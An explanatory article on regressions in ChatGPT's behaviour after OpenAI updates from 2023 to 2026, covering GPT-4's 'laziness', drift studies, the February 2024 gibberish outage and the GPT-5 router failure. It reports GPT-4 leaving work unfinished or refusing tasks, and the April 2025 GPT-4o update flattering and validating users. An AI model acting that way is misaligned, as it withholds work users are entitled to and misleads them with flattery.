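# OpenAI's repeated ChatGPT behavior regressions after model updates

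## How ChatGPT is updated and what counts as a regression

ChatGPT is a conversational assistant that OpenAI, a San Francisco artificial-intelligence company, released to the public in November 2022. A user types a message, and a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text, writes the reply. In April 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

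OpenAI changes ChatGPT often, usually to improve it, but several times the assistant has unintentionally become worse. Software engineers call this a regression. Users complained in late 2023 that ChatGPT had become lazy, in February 2024 it produced gibberish, and in April 2025 it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Whether OpenAI has got better at avoiding regressions depends on whether the same behavior came back, whether the same kind of cause came back, and whether the company caught the fault before release.

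### The parts that produce an answer

A language model is built around a very long list of numbers called weights. To answer a message, OpenAI's computers use the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They pick one token, add it to the text and repeat the process until the reply is complete. The pick is partly random, so the same question can get a good answer now and a poor one five minutes later, even though nobody has changed anything.

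A snapshot is one fixed version of the weights a model learns in training. Product names don't reliably identify which snapshot is running. In August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, into ChatGPT, while July versions with the same names stayed in Codex, its programming tool, and in Work, its mode for longer professional tasks. OpenAI distinguished them by month in its system card, the report on safety tests that it publishes with a major model. A complaint that "GPT-5.6 has got worse" may therefore be true of only one part of the product. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* reported that the "GPT-6.2" that appeared in ChatGPT's menu in November 2026 was also a variant, a version of GPT-6.2 Sol that OpenAI had tuned for everyday conversation.

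Much of ChatGPT's behavior can change without any change to the model's weights. The quickest way to change it is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI did this on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The model also receives earlier messages in the conversation and, for many users, saved memories and personal settings, so two people who type the same question may be giving it quite different text.

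ChatGPT also has a router, which selects the model that answers. It arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025 and chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before replying. According to a copy of OpenAI's notice on the product site devicebase, OpenAI later removed this automatic switching for people on the free plan and on Go, a paid plan below Plus, and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose reasoning themselves. That change alone could give a free user a shallower answer to a hard question.

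Reasoning models also have a setting for how long they spend before answering. By August 2026, ChatGPT offered a slider with five positions for this, The Decoder reported. OpenAI wrote that moving the slider up should feel like the same model taking more time, not like switching to a different model.

The last step is serving, in which software and chips carry out the model's calculations for millions of people at once. If they compute wrongly, the model produces nonsense even when its weights are good, which is roughly what happened in February 2024.

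### From base model to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the flattering update, gives the clearest account of how a new snapshot is made. In pre-training, a model first learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so OpenAI then uses post-training to turn it into a good one.

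Post-training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores come from several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave.

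The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. OpenAI gives no formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum, $R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$, where each $r$ is a score and each $w$ is its weight. In an invented example, answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for being liked, while answer B scores 0.7 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, A wins by 0.82 to 0.74. If it counts for 60%, B wins by 0.78 to 0.74. The change in weights pushes training toward the more likeable but less correct answer, even though nobody has instructed the model to be less accurate.

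OpenAI rarely changes only one thing at a time. Between May 2024 and May 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update it ran new post-training, and staff often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. This is efficient, but separate tests can't show how the adjustments interact. Ten adjustments form 45 pairs, any of which might interact badly, and only tests of the combined model can reveal that. OpenAI's early assessment of the April 2025 update was that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated users at the expense of truth or their interests.

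The combined model then goes through several kinds of check:

- An offline evaluation runs it on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees it.
- In a spot check, which OpenAI's staff call a "vibe check", experienced people talk to the model and judge how it behaves.
- Safety evaluations look for dangerous answers. Some of them are launch gates, meaning that a failure stops the release.
- In an A/B test a small share of users get the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with those of users on the old one.

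If a problem appears after release, OpenAI can patch the system prompt or roll back to the earlier version. Its safety checks cover some conditions better than others. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most use happens there, so the evaluations could miss a fault that appeared only at higher settings.

### What counts as a regression

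A regression is an unintended worsening of a product's behavior after a change to it. The standard is the earlier version rather than an ideal, so a model that has always invented references has not regressed when it invents another. The change can be in any of the parts above.

The word "unintended" is the difficult part, as an episode from early 2026 shows. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The change also unintentionally shortened the Extended setting. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February but kept Standard short, having reduced it again on 3 February. Users who found GPT-5.2 hastier that January may well have been right whether they used Standard or Extended, but only the change to Extended was a regression, because it was unintended.

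Many of the changes users resent are deliberate. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, people found it "colder". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the complaint and said the company had already made the tone warmer, according to Asianet Newsable, which relayed a CNBC report. Particle.news' *OpenAI Softens GPT-5 After Backlash, Restores GPT-4o, and Accelerates Shift to GPT-6* says OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for paying users. The company had misjudged its users, but it had meant to replace the model. The merger of ChatGPT's Chat and Work tabs, which OpenAI began testing on a small group of subscribers in November 2026, was also deliberate. TechRadar's *‘So many of us DON'T want this!’* reported that one of them complained that "every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone".

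Tone is especially prone to this because no setting pleases everyone. Nineteen days after making GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, OpenAI released an update to make it more measured. "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better," Altman wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Users who liked the January version could reasonably have called the February one a decline.

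Losses that OpenAI measured and published, but released anyway, are harder to classify. On 29 October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free plan, to give "more concise" answers with less "excessively flattering language", according to release notes that Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes* quoted in French. The updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than August's GPT-5.6 Luna, according to an addendum to the system card. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, average answer length fell by about 12% and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, Infobae reported. The score on OpenAI's mental-health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error near one point for the new version, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

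GPT-6.2, which reached ChatGPT on 23 November, also had mixed results. Its success rate on difficult instructions rose from 62.5% to 78.1%. Clubic reported that its success rate on tests of legitimate requests to depart from OpenAI's default rules of behavior fell from 60.6% to 48.6%.

It seems more useful to call these added errors accepted tradeoffs, though they could also be called regressions, since presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted them. Better tests would help with faults that nobody noticed, but avoiding losses that somebody saw and approved requires different priorities. The distinction makes no difference to a person who gets a wrong answer about a medicine.

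### Telling a fault from an impression

Users sometimes complain that ChatGPT has gotten worse when the model hasn't changed. With 500 million weekly users, a run of bad answers that happens by chance to one person in a thousand will affect 500,000 people a week, and if a few hundred of them post screenshots, it can look as if quality has collapsed. People may also notice a model's weaknesses only after the novelty wears off. Complaints are therefore a reason to investigate, but by themselves they are poor evidence of a regression.

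Better evidence comes from running the same prompts on the old and new versions with identical settings, repeating each prompt many times because the outputs vary randomly. Outsiders can do part of this through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use the models. Some model labels in the API include a date and always refer to the same snapshot, while others are switched to newer snapshots over time. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o under the label "chatgpt-4o-latest", which pointed to the newest snapshot, and planned to release a dated version some weeks later. Even a well-controlled API comparison tests mainly the weights, so it can miss a fault in ChatGPT's system prompt, its router or a user's memories.

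Restoring the old version is a stronger test. If the behavior then disappears, the change very probably caused it. OpenAI can also check whether complaints come mainly from users who have received the new version. If people on the old one complain just as much, something else is the cause. Only OpenAI has that data, so outsiders depend on what it discloses.

Telling a fault from an unpopular decision requires evidence of what OpenAI intended, ideally from before the complaints began. The natural source is its release notes, but they have often given little detail. In the August 2024 notes, OpenAI admitted that it had not worked out how to describe in detail what an update changed. In its note on the update of 25 April 2025, it promised a model "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Four days later, it announced that it had reverted that update because of sycophancy.

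### The episodes from 2023 to 2026

The table applies these distinctions. Its October 2026 entry for GPT-6 Luna is based on test results that OpenAI published at launch in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Luna scored 0.734, down from its predecessor's 0.927, on a test of whether the model avoids encouraging emotional reliance in users under 18, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

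| Date | What users saw | Part at fault | Did OpenAI explain it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 gave short or unfinished answers | Unknown | It acknowledged the complaints but gave no specific cause | Unresolved |
| February 2024 | Replies turned into gibberish | Serving software | Yes, in a short incident report | Regression |
| 24–29 April 2025 | GPT-4o flattered users and validated their doubts and anger | Post-training | Yes, in two public posts | Regression |
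| June 2025 | A new o4-mini snapshot set off more automated content flags | New snapshot | It named the symptom and not the cause | Regression |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 seemed less capable on its first day | Router | Yes, Altman said that it had broken | Regression |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 felt "colder" than GPT-4o | Tone of the new model | Altman acknowledged it | Deliberate replacement |
| Late 2025 to spring 2026 | Models kept mentioning goblins | Reward signal | Yes, in a public post | Regression |
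| 10 January to 4 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 spent less time on questions at the Extended setting | Reasoning-time setting | Yes, in the release notes | Regression |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant used teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Not stated | It announced a fix without a cause | Probably a regression |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna gave longer answers and did worse on the under-18 reliance test | New model | It published the scores | Accepted cost |
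| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna became terser and made more factual errors | New snapshot | It published the results | Accepted cost |
| 23 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 followed fewer legitimate requests to depart from default behavior | New model | It published the score | Accepted cost |
| November 2026 | Trial users missed ChatGPT's personality after the merger of Chat and Work | Product design | It announced the change | Deliberate |

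The entries from 21 September to 30 October 2026 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) contain no reports of a rollback or unintended change in behavior. Neither do the entries from 10 to 13 November in *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino-language edition of OpenAI's newer notes page. Most of the entries concern new features and subscription plans. The lack of reported problems is only mildly reassuring about the autumn, because the shortened Extended setting had been live for more than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed it, and a fault from November could come to light just as late.

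## The 2023 complaints that GPT-4 had become lazy

In November 2023, GPT-4 users began to complain that it no longer finished its work. Matsakis (2023), in the Semafor article *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*, collected examples. When Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, asked for a list of upcoming calendar dates, GPT-4 first suggested that he use a different tool. When he asked for roughly 50 lines of code, it wrote a few examples as a template for him to complete. Other users reported outright refusals. Programmers often got functions containing only a comment such as "implement method here". CIO Dive quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, as saying that the model could still carry out tasks but prompted users to do the work.

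On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X that it had heard the feedback, had not updated the model since 11 November, and had not made it lazy on purpose. In another post the same day, which Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduced, OpenAI ruled out some readers' interpretation that the model had changed by itself. The company wrote that differences in behavior can be subtle, that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice. OpenAI's denial of an update covered only the four weeks after 11 November, so the update of that date, or an earlier one, could still have made GPT-4 lazier.

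The rest of the thread described training chat models as "not a clean industrial process" and, as The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reported, an "artisanal, multi-person effort". Two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style, readiness to refuse, test scores and even political bias. The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* reported that an OpenAI developer who posts as "Roon" later made the same point about GPT-4o and blamed random elements in training. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a few short answers that happened to score well early on could push the whole run toward shorter answers.

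If that is what happened in 2023, there may have been no faulty component for OpenAI to find, and it would have had to rely on testing to catch the problem. OpenAI wrote on 9 December that it uses offline evaluations and A/B tests to decide whether each new model improves on the old one, and the November version had presumably passed both.

### Whether the November model was worse

The obvious possible cause is GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to developers at a lower price. Its first snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview, was named after 6 November, and the complaints grew over the following weeks. But many other things could have changed in the same month. According to Matsakis, two OpenAI employees said publicly that a known software bug explained at least some of the cases.

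The best outside measurement comes from aider, an open-source tool for editing code with a language model. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a test that aider's developer built from 89 tasks meant to provoke laziness. Each task asks the model to turn a method (a function that belongs to a larger unit of code) from a long file into a stand-alone function. A script checks that the new function contains about as much code as the old one, so an answer that replaces code with a placeholder comment fails.

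The November snapshot passed 20% of the tasks and left lazy comments in 12 of them, while the June 2023 snapshot passed 26%. The gap in pass rates amounts to about five tasks and could easily have arisen by chance. The June model was also at a disadvantage because 28% of the files were too long for it to read. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 Turbo was lazy on this kind of work, but not that it was lazier than its predecessor.

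The answer format affected the results far more than the choice of model snapshot did. When aider had the models write changes as a "unified diff", a standard listing of added and removed lines that other programs can read, the November model's score rose to 61% and the June model's to 59%. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. Both models could evidently do much of the work they had been skipping.

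Laziness also depended heavily on the task. GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on two or three (about 2%) of the 133 mostly small exercises in aider's older set, compared with 13% of the tasks designed to provoke laziness. This fits OpenAI's remark about a subset of prompts and helps explain how one person could find the model useless while another noticed nothing.

### The dispute over drift in the summer of 2023

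There had been a similar argument a few months earlier, when OpenAI replaced the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 with the June one and some users complained that quality had dropped. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to both snapshots through the API. They found large changes in both directions:

| Task given to GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
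|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counts "happy numbers" in an interval correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writes code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that runs once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answers an opinion-survey question | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers questions that need several Wikipedia look-ups | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answers US medical-exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

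(A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

Many people read an early version of the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished a model's capability, what it can do under some prompt, from its behavior, what it does under a particular prompt. Most of the capability comes from pre-training, which OpenAI doesn't repeat for an update. The later and much cheaper fine-tuning changes behavior, so one should expect drift in behavior rather than capability.

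Narayanan and Kapoor also found two flaws in the tests. The code test counted an answer as a failure if the model had put formatting marks around a correct program. The 500 numbers in the prime test were all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime) and concluded that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", that the June one almost always answered "composite", and that neither was doing the arithmetic.

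The table's figures come from a revised version of the paper that addresses both points. With the formatting marks stripped out, the June model's code was better than March's. The prime test now has 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March model still scores 84%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was only guessing. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, because those are easy to spot. Chen and colleagues sampled uniformly between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. So the March model could recognize easy composites, such as even numbers, while failing to check the hard ones.

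Even so, the revised figures mostly support the distinction between behavior and capability. The prompt told the model to think step by step. GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average in March but only 4 in June, enough for little more than a one-word answer. Without that instruction, the March model scored 59.6% and the June model 51.0%. That gap of about 9 points, compared with 33 with the instruction, suggests that most of the drop came from the June model not writing out its working. This resembles what people called laziness in November, but the study compared snapshots older than GPT-4 Turbo, so it can't explain the November complaints.

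Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction may be little comfort to users. If a company's software expects bare code, it breaks when the model starts adding formatting marks, even if the code itself is good.

### Cost saving and changed expectations

OpenAI had a motive to make answers shorter, because every token the model writes takes computation. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated in February 2023 that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run, and in mid-November OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new paying subscribers because it had run short of capacity. Matsakis, who described this motive, also wrote that there was no evidence that OpenAI was deliberately shortening answers.

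In one version of the theory, the laziness was unintended. Some suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 Turbo cheaper through further distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, and that some ability had been lost as a result. The Decoder mentioned this as a possible explanation for GPT-4 Turbo's worse results on some coding tests. It's plausible, but the unified-diff result counts against it as an explanation of the laziness, since a model that had lost the ability to write the code shouldn't recover it when asked for a different format.

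There is also reason to doubt that OpenAI shortened answers on purpose. Shorter answers save money on subscribers, who pay a flat fee, but the same laziness appeared in the API, where developers pay by the token and shorter answers also bring in less revenue. Users who get half a program will often ask for the rest, which reduces any savings. OpenAI did deliberately shorten GPT-5.2's thinking time in 2026, but it announced a reason, and that decision is little evidence of what happened in 2023.

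Some of the complaints in any month probably came from a change in users rather than in GPT-4. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought during the summer dispute that people were seeing more of the flaws because the novelty had worn off. That can't explain the placeholder comments in 12 of 89 test tasks, which were there regardless of what users expected, but it could explain why people began to complain about a habit that earlier models may have shared. Willison also complained that OpenAI published no release notes that would let anyone check whether the model had changed.

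The remedies users recommended to each other show how unreliable impressions can be. One person replied to OpenAI's post that telling ChatGPT "I have no fingers" fixed the problem. Aider's developer tested a prompt in which the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatized by truncated code. The prompt lowered scores in both answer formats.

### The winter-break hypothesis

One unusual explanation was that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people do less in December. A system prompt can include the date, and Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote the drift study, told CIO Dive that training text from December might be less detailed than text from May.

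Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal-data company, tested the idea through the API. He repeatedly gave GPT-4 Turbo the same task, to write machine-learning code without using libraries. He collected 477 answers with a system prompt saying it was May and 477 with one saying it was December. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. A t-test, the usual method for comparing two averages, gave a probability below 0.00000023 that chance alone would produce a gap this large.

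Some people couldn't reproduce the result. Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, argued that Lynch's t-test was invalid because answer lengths don't follow the normal distribution it assumes. He ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*.

Arawjo's statistical objection seems weaker than it sounds, because with 477 answers on each side a t-test is usually reliable even if the lengths aren't normally distributed. Failed attempts to repeat the result are also weak evidence against it unless they used large samples. Lynch's figures imply that answer lengths had a standard deviation of roughly 630, so a tester would need about 140 answers per month for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 212. With 50 per month, the tester would miss it about 60% of the time.

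The bigger problem is that Lynch compared only two months using one prompt, so nobody can tell an effect of winter from the effect of changing any word in the system prompt. If March and September had also produced slightly different averages, the May–December gap would not suggest a winter effect. Zaharia thought the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Even a real 5% difference wouldn't explain the complaints, which were about missing functions and refused requests. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* (2024) noted that the models didn't recover immediately in January and that OpenAI had denied the seasonal theory.

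### Why this kind of regression is hard to confirm

Suppose that an old version leaves 5% of its answers unfinished and a new one leaves 8%. A tester runs $n$ different prompts on each version. The usual standards are 5% significance, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means having an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The number of prompts needed for each version is then approximately

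$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of unfinished answers, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With 0.05 and 0.08 the result is about 1,055. A company can run that many prompts in an afternoon.

But if OpenAI was right that only a subset of prompts had degraded, the tester has a much harder job. The same rise from 5% to 8%, confined to a tenth of all prompts, moves the overall rate from 5% to just 5.3%:

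| Share of prompts affected | Overall rate in the new version | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0% | 1,055 |
| Half | 6.5% | about 3,800 |
| A fifth | 5.6% | about 22,000 |
| A tenth | 5.3% | about 85,000 |

Each time the affected share halves, the number of prompts roughly quadruples, because the difference between the rates appears squared in the formula.

Someone who already knew which tenth of the prompts had gone wrong could test only those and would again need only 1,055. Aider's developer did something like this by choosing refactoring tasks in long files, but he had already seen the model be lazy on similar tasks. His test also had only 89 tasks, so it would reliably detect only a fall from the June model's 26% to about 10%.

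OpenAI has more than enough traffic to supply 85,000 prompts, but judging whether each of 170,000 answers is finished is expensive and requires a person or an automatic grader that makes mistakes. An A/B test avoids this step by relying on users' ratings and usage, but these may not reveal the fault. A user who has to ask for the rest of a function sends an extra message, which may look like a sign of greater enjoyment in the usage statistics. The new version may also be better at other things. James Zou, who co-wrote the drift study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was improving or declining.

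A model's answers can also vary at random without any update. Chen and colleagues tested for this by asking GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, the same survey questions twice. The March version gave different answers to 2.8% of them and the June version to 7.0%, while 27% of answers changed between March and June, so that drift was clearly real. Few researchers make this check. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), those figures are still the closest published equivalent of a test in which nothing has changed, and none of the drift studies it reviews states how small a change it could detect. Without that information, readers can't tell how large a change a study may have missed when it reports "no change".

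### The January 2024 fix

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new snapshot, gpt-4-0125-preview. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) said that the snapshot completed tasks like code generation more thoroughly than the previous preview model and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". OpenAI's attempt to fix the problem with a new snapshot is perhaps the best evidence that the November snapshot was at least partly at fault. The post didn't explain what had gone wrong or what OpenAI had changed. It also didn't report how often either snapshot left work unfinished, though it gave benchmark scores for two unrelated models that help software search through text.

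Aider's developer ran his test on the new snapshot and reported mixed results in *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*. The snapshot did better than the November model in the older answer format but worse in the unified-diff format, which gave both models their better results. Overall, he judged the new snapshot lazier.

Tom's Guide reported that Sam Altman joked on X on 4 February that GPT-4 had been slow to act on its New Year's resolutions, and claimed that it was now "much less lazy". He gave no numbers. Aider's result is for a snapshot in the API, and ChatGPT may have been running a different version by then, so the result doesn't refute his claim.

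In April OpenAI released another snapshot, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reports that it scored 34% on the laziness test, compared with 61% for the November model in its better format. Aider's developer called the new model the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models "by a significant margin" and kept the November snapshot, which had set off the complaints, as his tool's default. On this measure, the laziness had returned within three months of the fix, and an outsider documented it after release. It is impossible to say whether the cause was the same, because OpenAI seems never to have published a cause for the laziness or a measurement of it. After the sycophantic update of 2025, by contrast, OpenAI publicly described both its training signals and its checks.

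## Faults in running the model, from the February 2024 gibberish onward

On 20 February 2024, less than four weeks after OpenAI released a snapshot meant to make GPT-4 less lazy, ChatGPT began to write nonsense. OpenAI fixed the problem within hours. About a day later, it reported that the software running the model had been producing wrong numbers, which would mean the model's weights were not at fault.

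### How the software picks a token

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which engineers call a logit. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. $T$ is the temperature, which the model's operator can set. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, so unlikely tokens appear more often.

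Suppose the text so far is "A computer is a" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The scores are invented:

| Token | Score | $e^{z}$ | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| machine | 5 | 148.4 | 72.7% | 59.2% |
| device | 4 | 54.6 | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| mouse | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "machine" if the number is below 0.727, "device" if it is between 0.727 and 0.995, and "mouse" otherwise. The draw lets the model phrase the same answer in different ways, but about once in 200 tries this model would call a computer a mouse.

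A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the small probabilities of all the unsuitable ones can add up. Anthropic, the OpenAI competitor that makes the Claude models, deals with this through "top-p sampling" (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). The software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%, and removes the rest. In the example, a 99% threshold would keep "machine" and "device" and remove "mouse".

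All this arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Engineers call running a trained model "inference". An inference kernel is a small program that performs one step of it on the GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers rewrite kernels to make them faster, and they may need different versions for different chips or for different ways of splitting a model across chips. A new kernel should give the same results as the old one, apart from tiny rounding differences.

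If it doesn't, the scores are wrong even though every weight is right. In the example, an error that raised the score of "mouse" from 0 to 4 would raise its probability from 0.5% to 21%. At that probability, top-p sampling would no longer remove it.

### The February 2024 outage

Users posted ChatGPT replies that switched between English, Spanish and Latin, with invented words and stray emojis. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) included one in which ChatGPT invited the user to "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". In another, it recommended a jazz album and then repeated "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. When asked what a computer is, it wrote of "a web of art for the country, a mouse of science", in an answer quoted by Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024). Several users said that replies began normally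 and then became incoherent.

OpenAI's status page, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), is the best record of the timing. It shows no time zone, but its first entries match Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) when compared with the US Eastern times in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night*.

| Time (UTC) | OpenAI's update |
|---|---|
| 20 February, 23:40 | Investigating reports of unexpected responses |
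| 20 February, 23:47 | Cause identified, repair under way |
| 21 February, 00:59 | Monitoring |
| 21 February, 07:14 | Resolved |
| 22 February, 01:02 | Write-up published |

Gizmodo reported that the problem was resolved at 11:14 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, nine hours later than the time on the status page. Gizmodo probably misread the time zone, since the status page's time, 07:14 UTC, was 11:14 p.m. on Tuesday in California.

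OpenAI marked the incident "resolved" 7 hours and 34 minutes after its first notice. The nonsense may have ended sooner for many users, because a company normally starts monitoring once a fix is in place. It must have begun before 23:40, since OpenAI was responding to reports, but the company gave only the date of the faulty change, 20 February. The status went from "investigating" to "identified" in only seven minutes, so either the engineers had started work before they posted the notice or a very recent change was an obvious candidate.

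### What OpenAI explained and what it left out

In a four-paragraph write-up, OpenAI (2024) said that "an optimization to the user experience" had introduced the bug. The model then "chose slightly wrong numbers" or, in more technical terms, "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". OpenAI didn't name the optimization, but since it involved kernels, it was probably meant to make ChatGPT faster.

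The phrase "slightly wrong numbers" is ambiguous, but the published replies fit errors in the tokens' scores better than errors in the numbers that identify tokens. Wrong scores make a poor but related token more likely to be drawn. The replies consist mostly of real words in a roughly grammatical order, and "mouse" is at least related to computers. If the software had instead picked the right token's neighbor on the list, say number 4,518 instead of 4,517, the result should have been random fragments, because tokens with neighboring numbers are usually unrelated.

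Some people suspected that OpenAI had raised the temperature, but Popular Science could not verify this. Wrong scores would also explain that suspicion, because a high temperature has a similar effect on the text, as the last column of the example shows. OpenAI blamed the kernels.

The phrase "certain GPU configurations" suggests that the fault depended on which machines answered a request, so one user could get nonsense while another had no trouble. The bug could have passed a test if OpenAI had tried the new kernels only on machines where they worked, but this is a guess, because OpenAI didn't explain why its checks had missed the fault. It also didn't disclose how many people were affected, how it found the problem, or whether it had restored the old kernels or repaired the new ones.

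The most important omission is a step to prevent a repeat, because a fairly simple one exists. Engineers can feed the same text through the old and new kernels on every GPU configuration in use and compare the scores before the random draw. Because these scores involve no randomness, a few prompts should expose an error big enough to produce gibberish. OpenAI may well have added such a check in 2024, but it didn't tell users.

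Even a thorough test of the weights before launch could not have caught this fault, because weights that pass on working kernels still fail when the kernels break.

### How small errors spoil a long answer

A fault that affects few tokens can still ruin most answers. Suppose each token has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer of $n$ tokens then has no errors with probability $0.98^n$. That is 67% for 20 tokens and 36% for 50, but only 1.8% for 200, which is about 150 words of English. On average, the first wrong token would be the fiftieth, so a reply could easily start normally and go wrong later.

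OpenAI published no error rate, but at a hypothetical rate of 2%, a 200-token answer would contain about four wrong tokens, which would make it odd but probably still readable. The replies of February 2024 were much worse than that, so either the error rate was far higher or early errors led to later ones. Errors aren't independent, because the model calculates each token from the text so far, including any wrong tokens. Once a reply has called a computer a mouse, for example, a sentence about mice becomes more likely. The model may also get back on track, and Anthropic found that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

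This kind of fault should be easy to detect on an affected machine. If 98% of ordinary answers contain an error, five or ten test prompts are enough, whereas detecting a rise in laziness that affects only a tenth of prompts could require 85,000. But even a million test prompts would miss the fault if they all ran on machines with a different configuration.

### The broken router at GPT-5's launch

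The new router, another part of the system around the model, failed on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI launched GPT-5. It had four GPT-5 variants to choose from, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*.

The next day Sam Altman wrote that "the autoswitcher broke and was out of commission for a chunk of the day", and that as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to the TechCrunch report *Sam Altman addresses ‘bumpy’ GPT-5 rollout*, he called the failure a "sev", engineers' shorthand for a serious incident, during a question session on Reddit.

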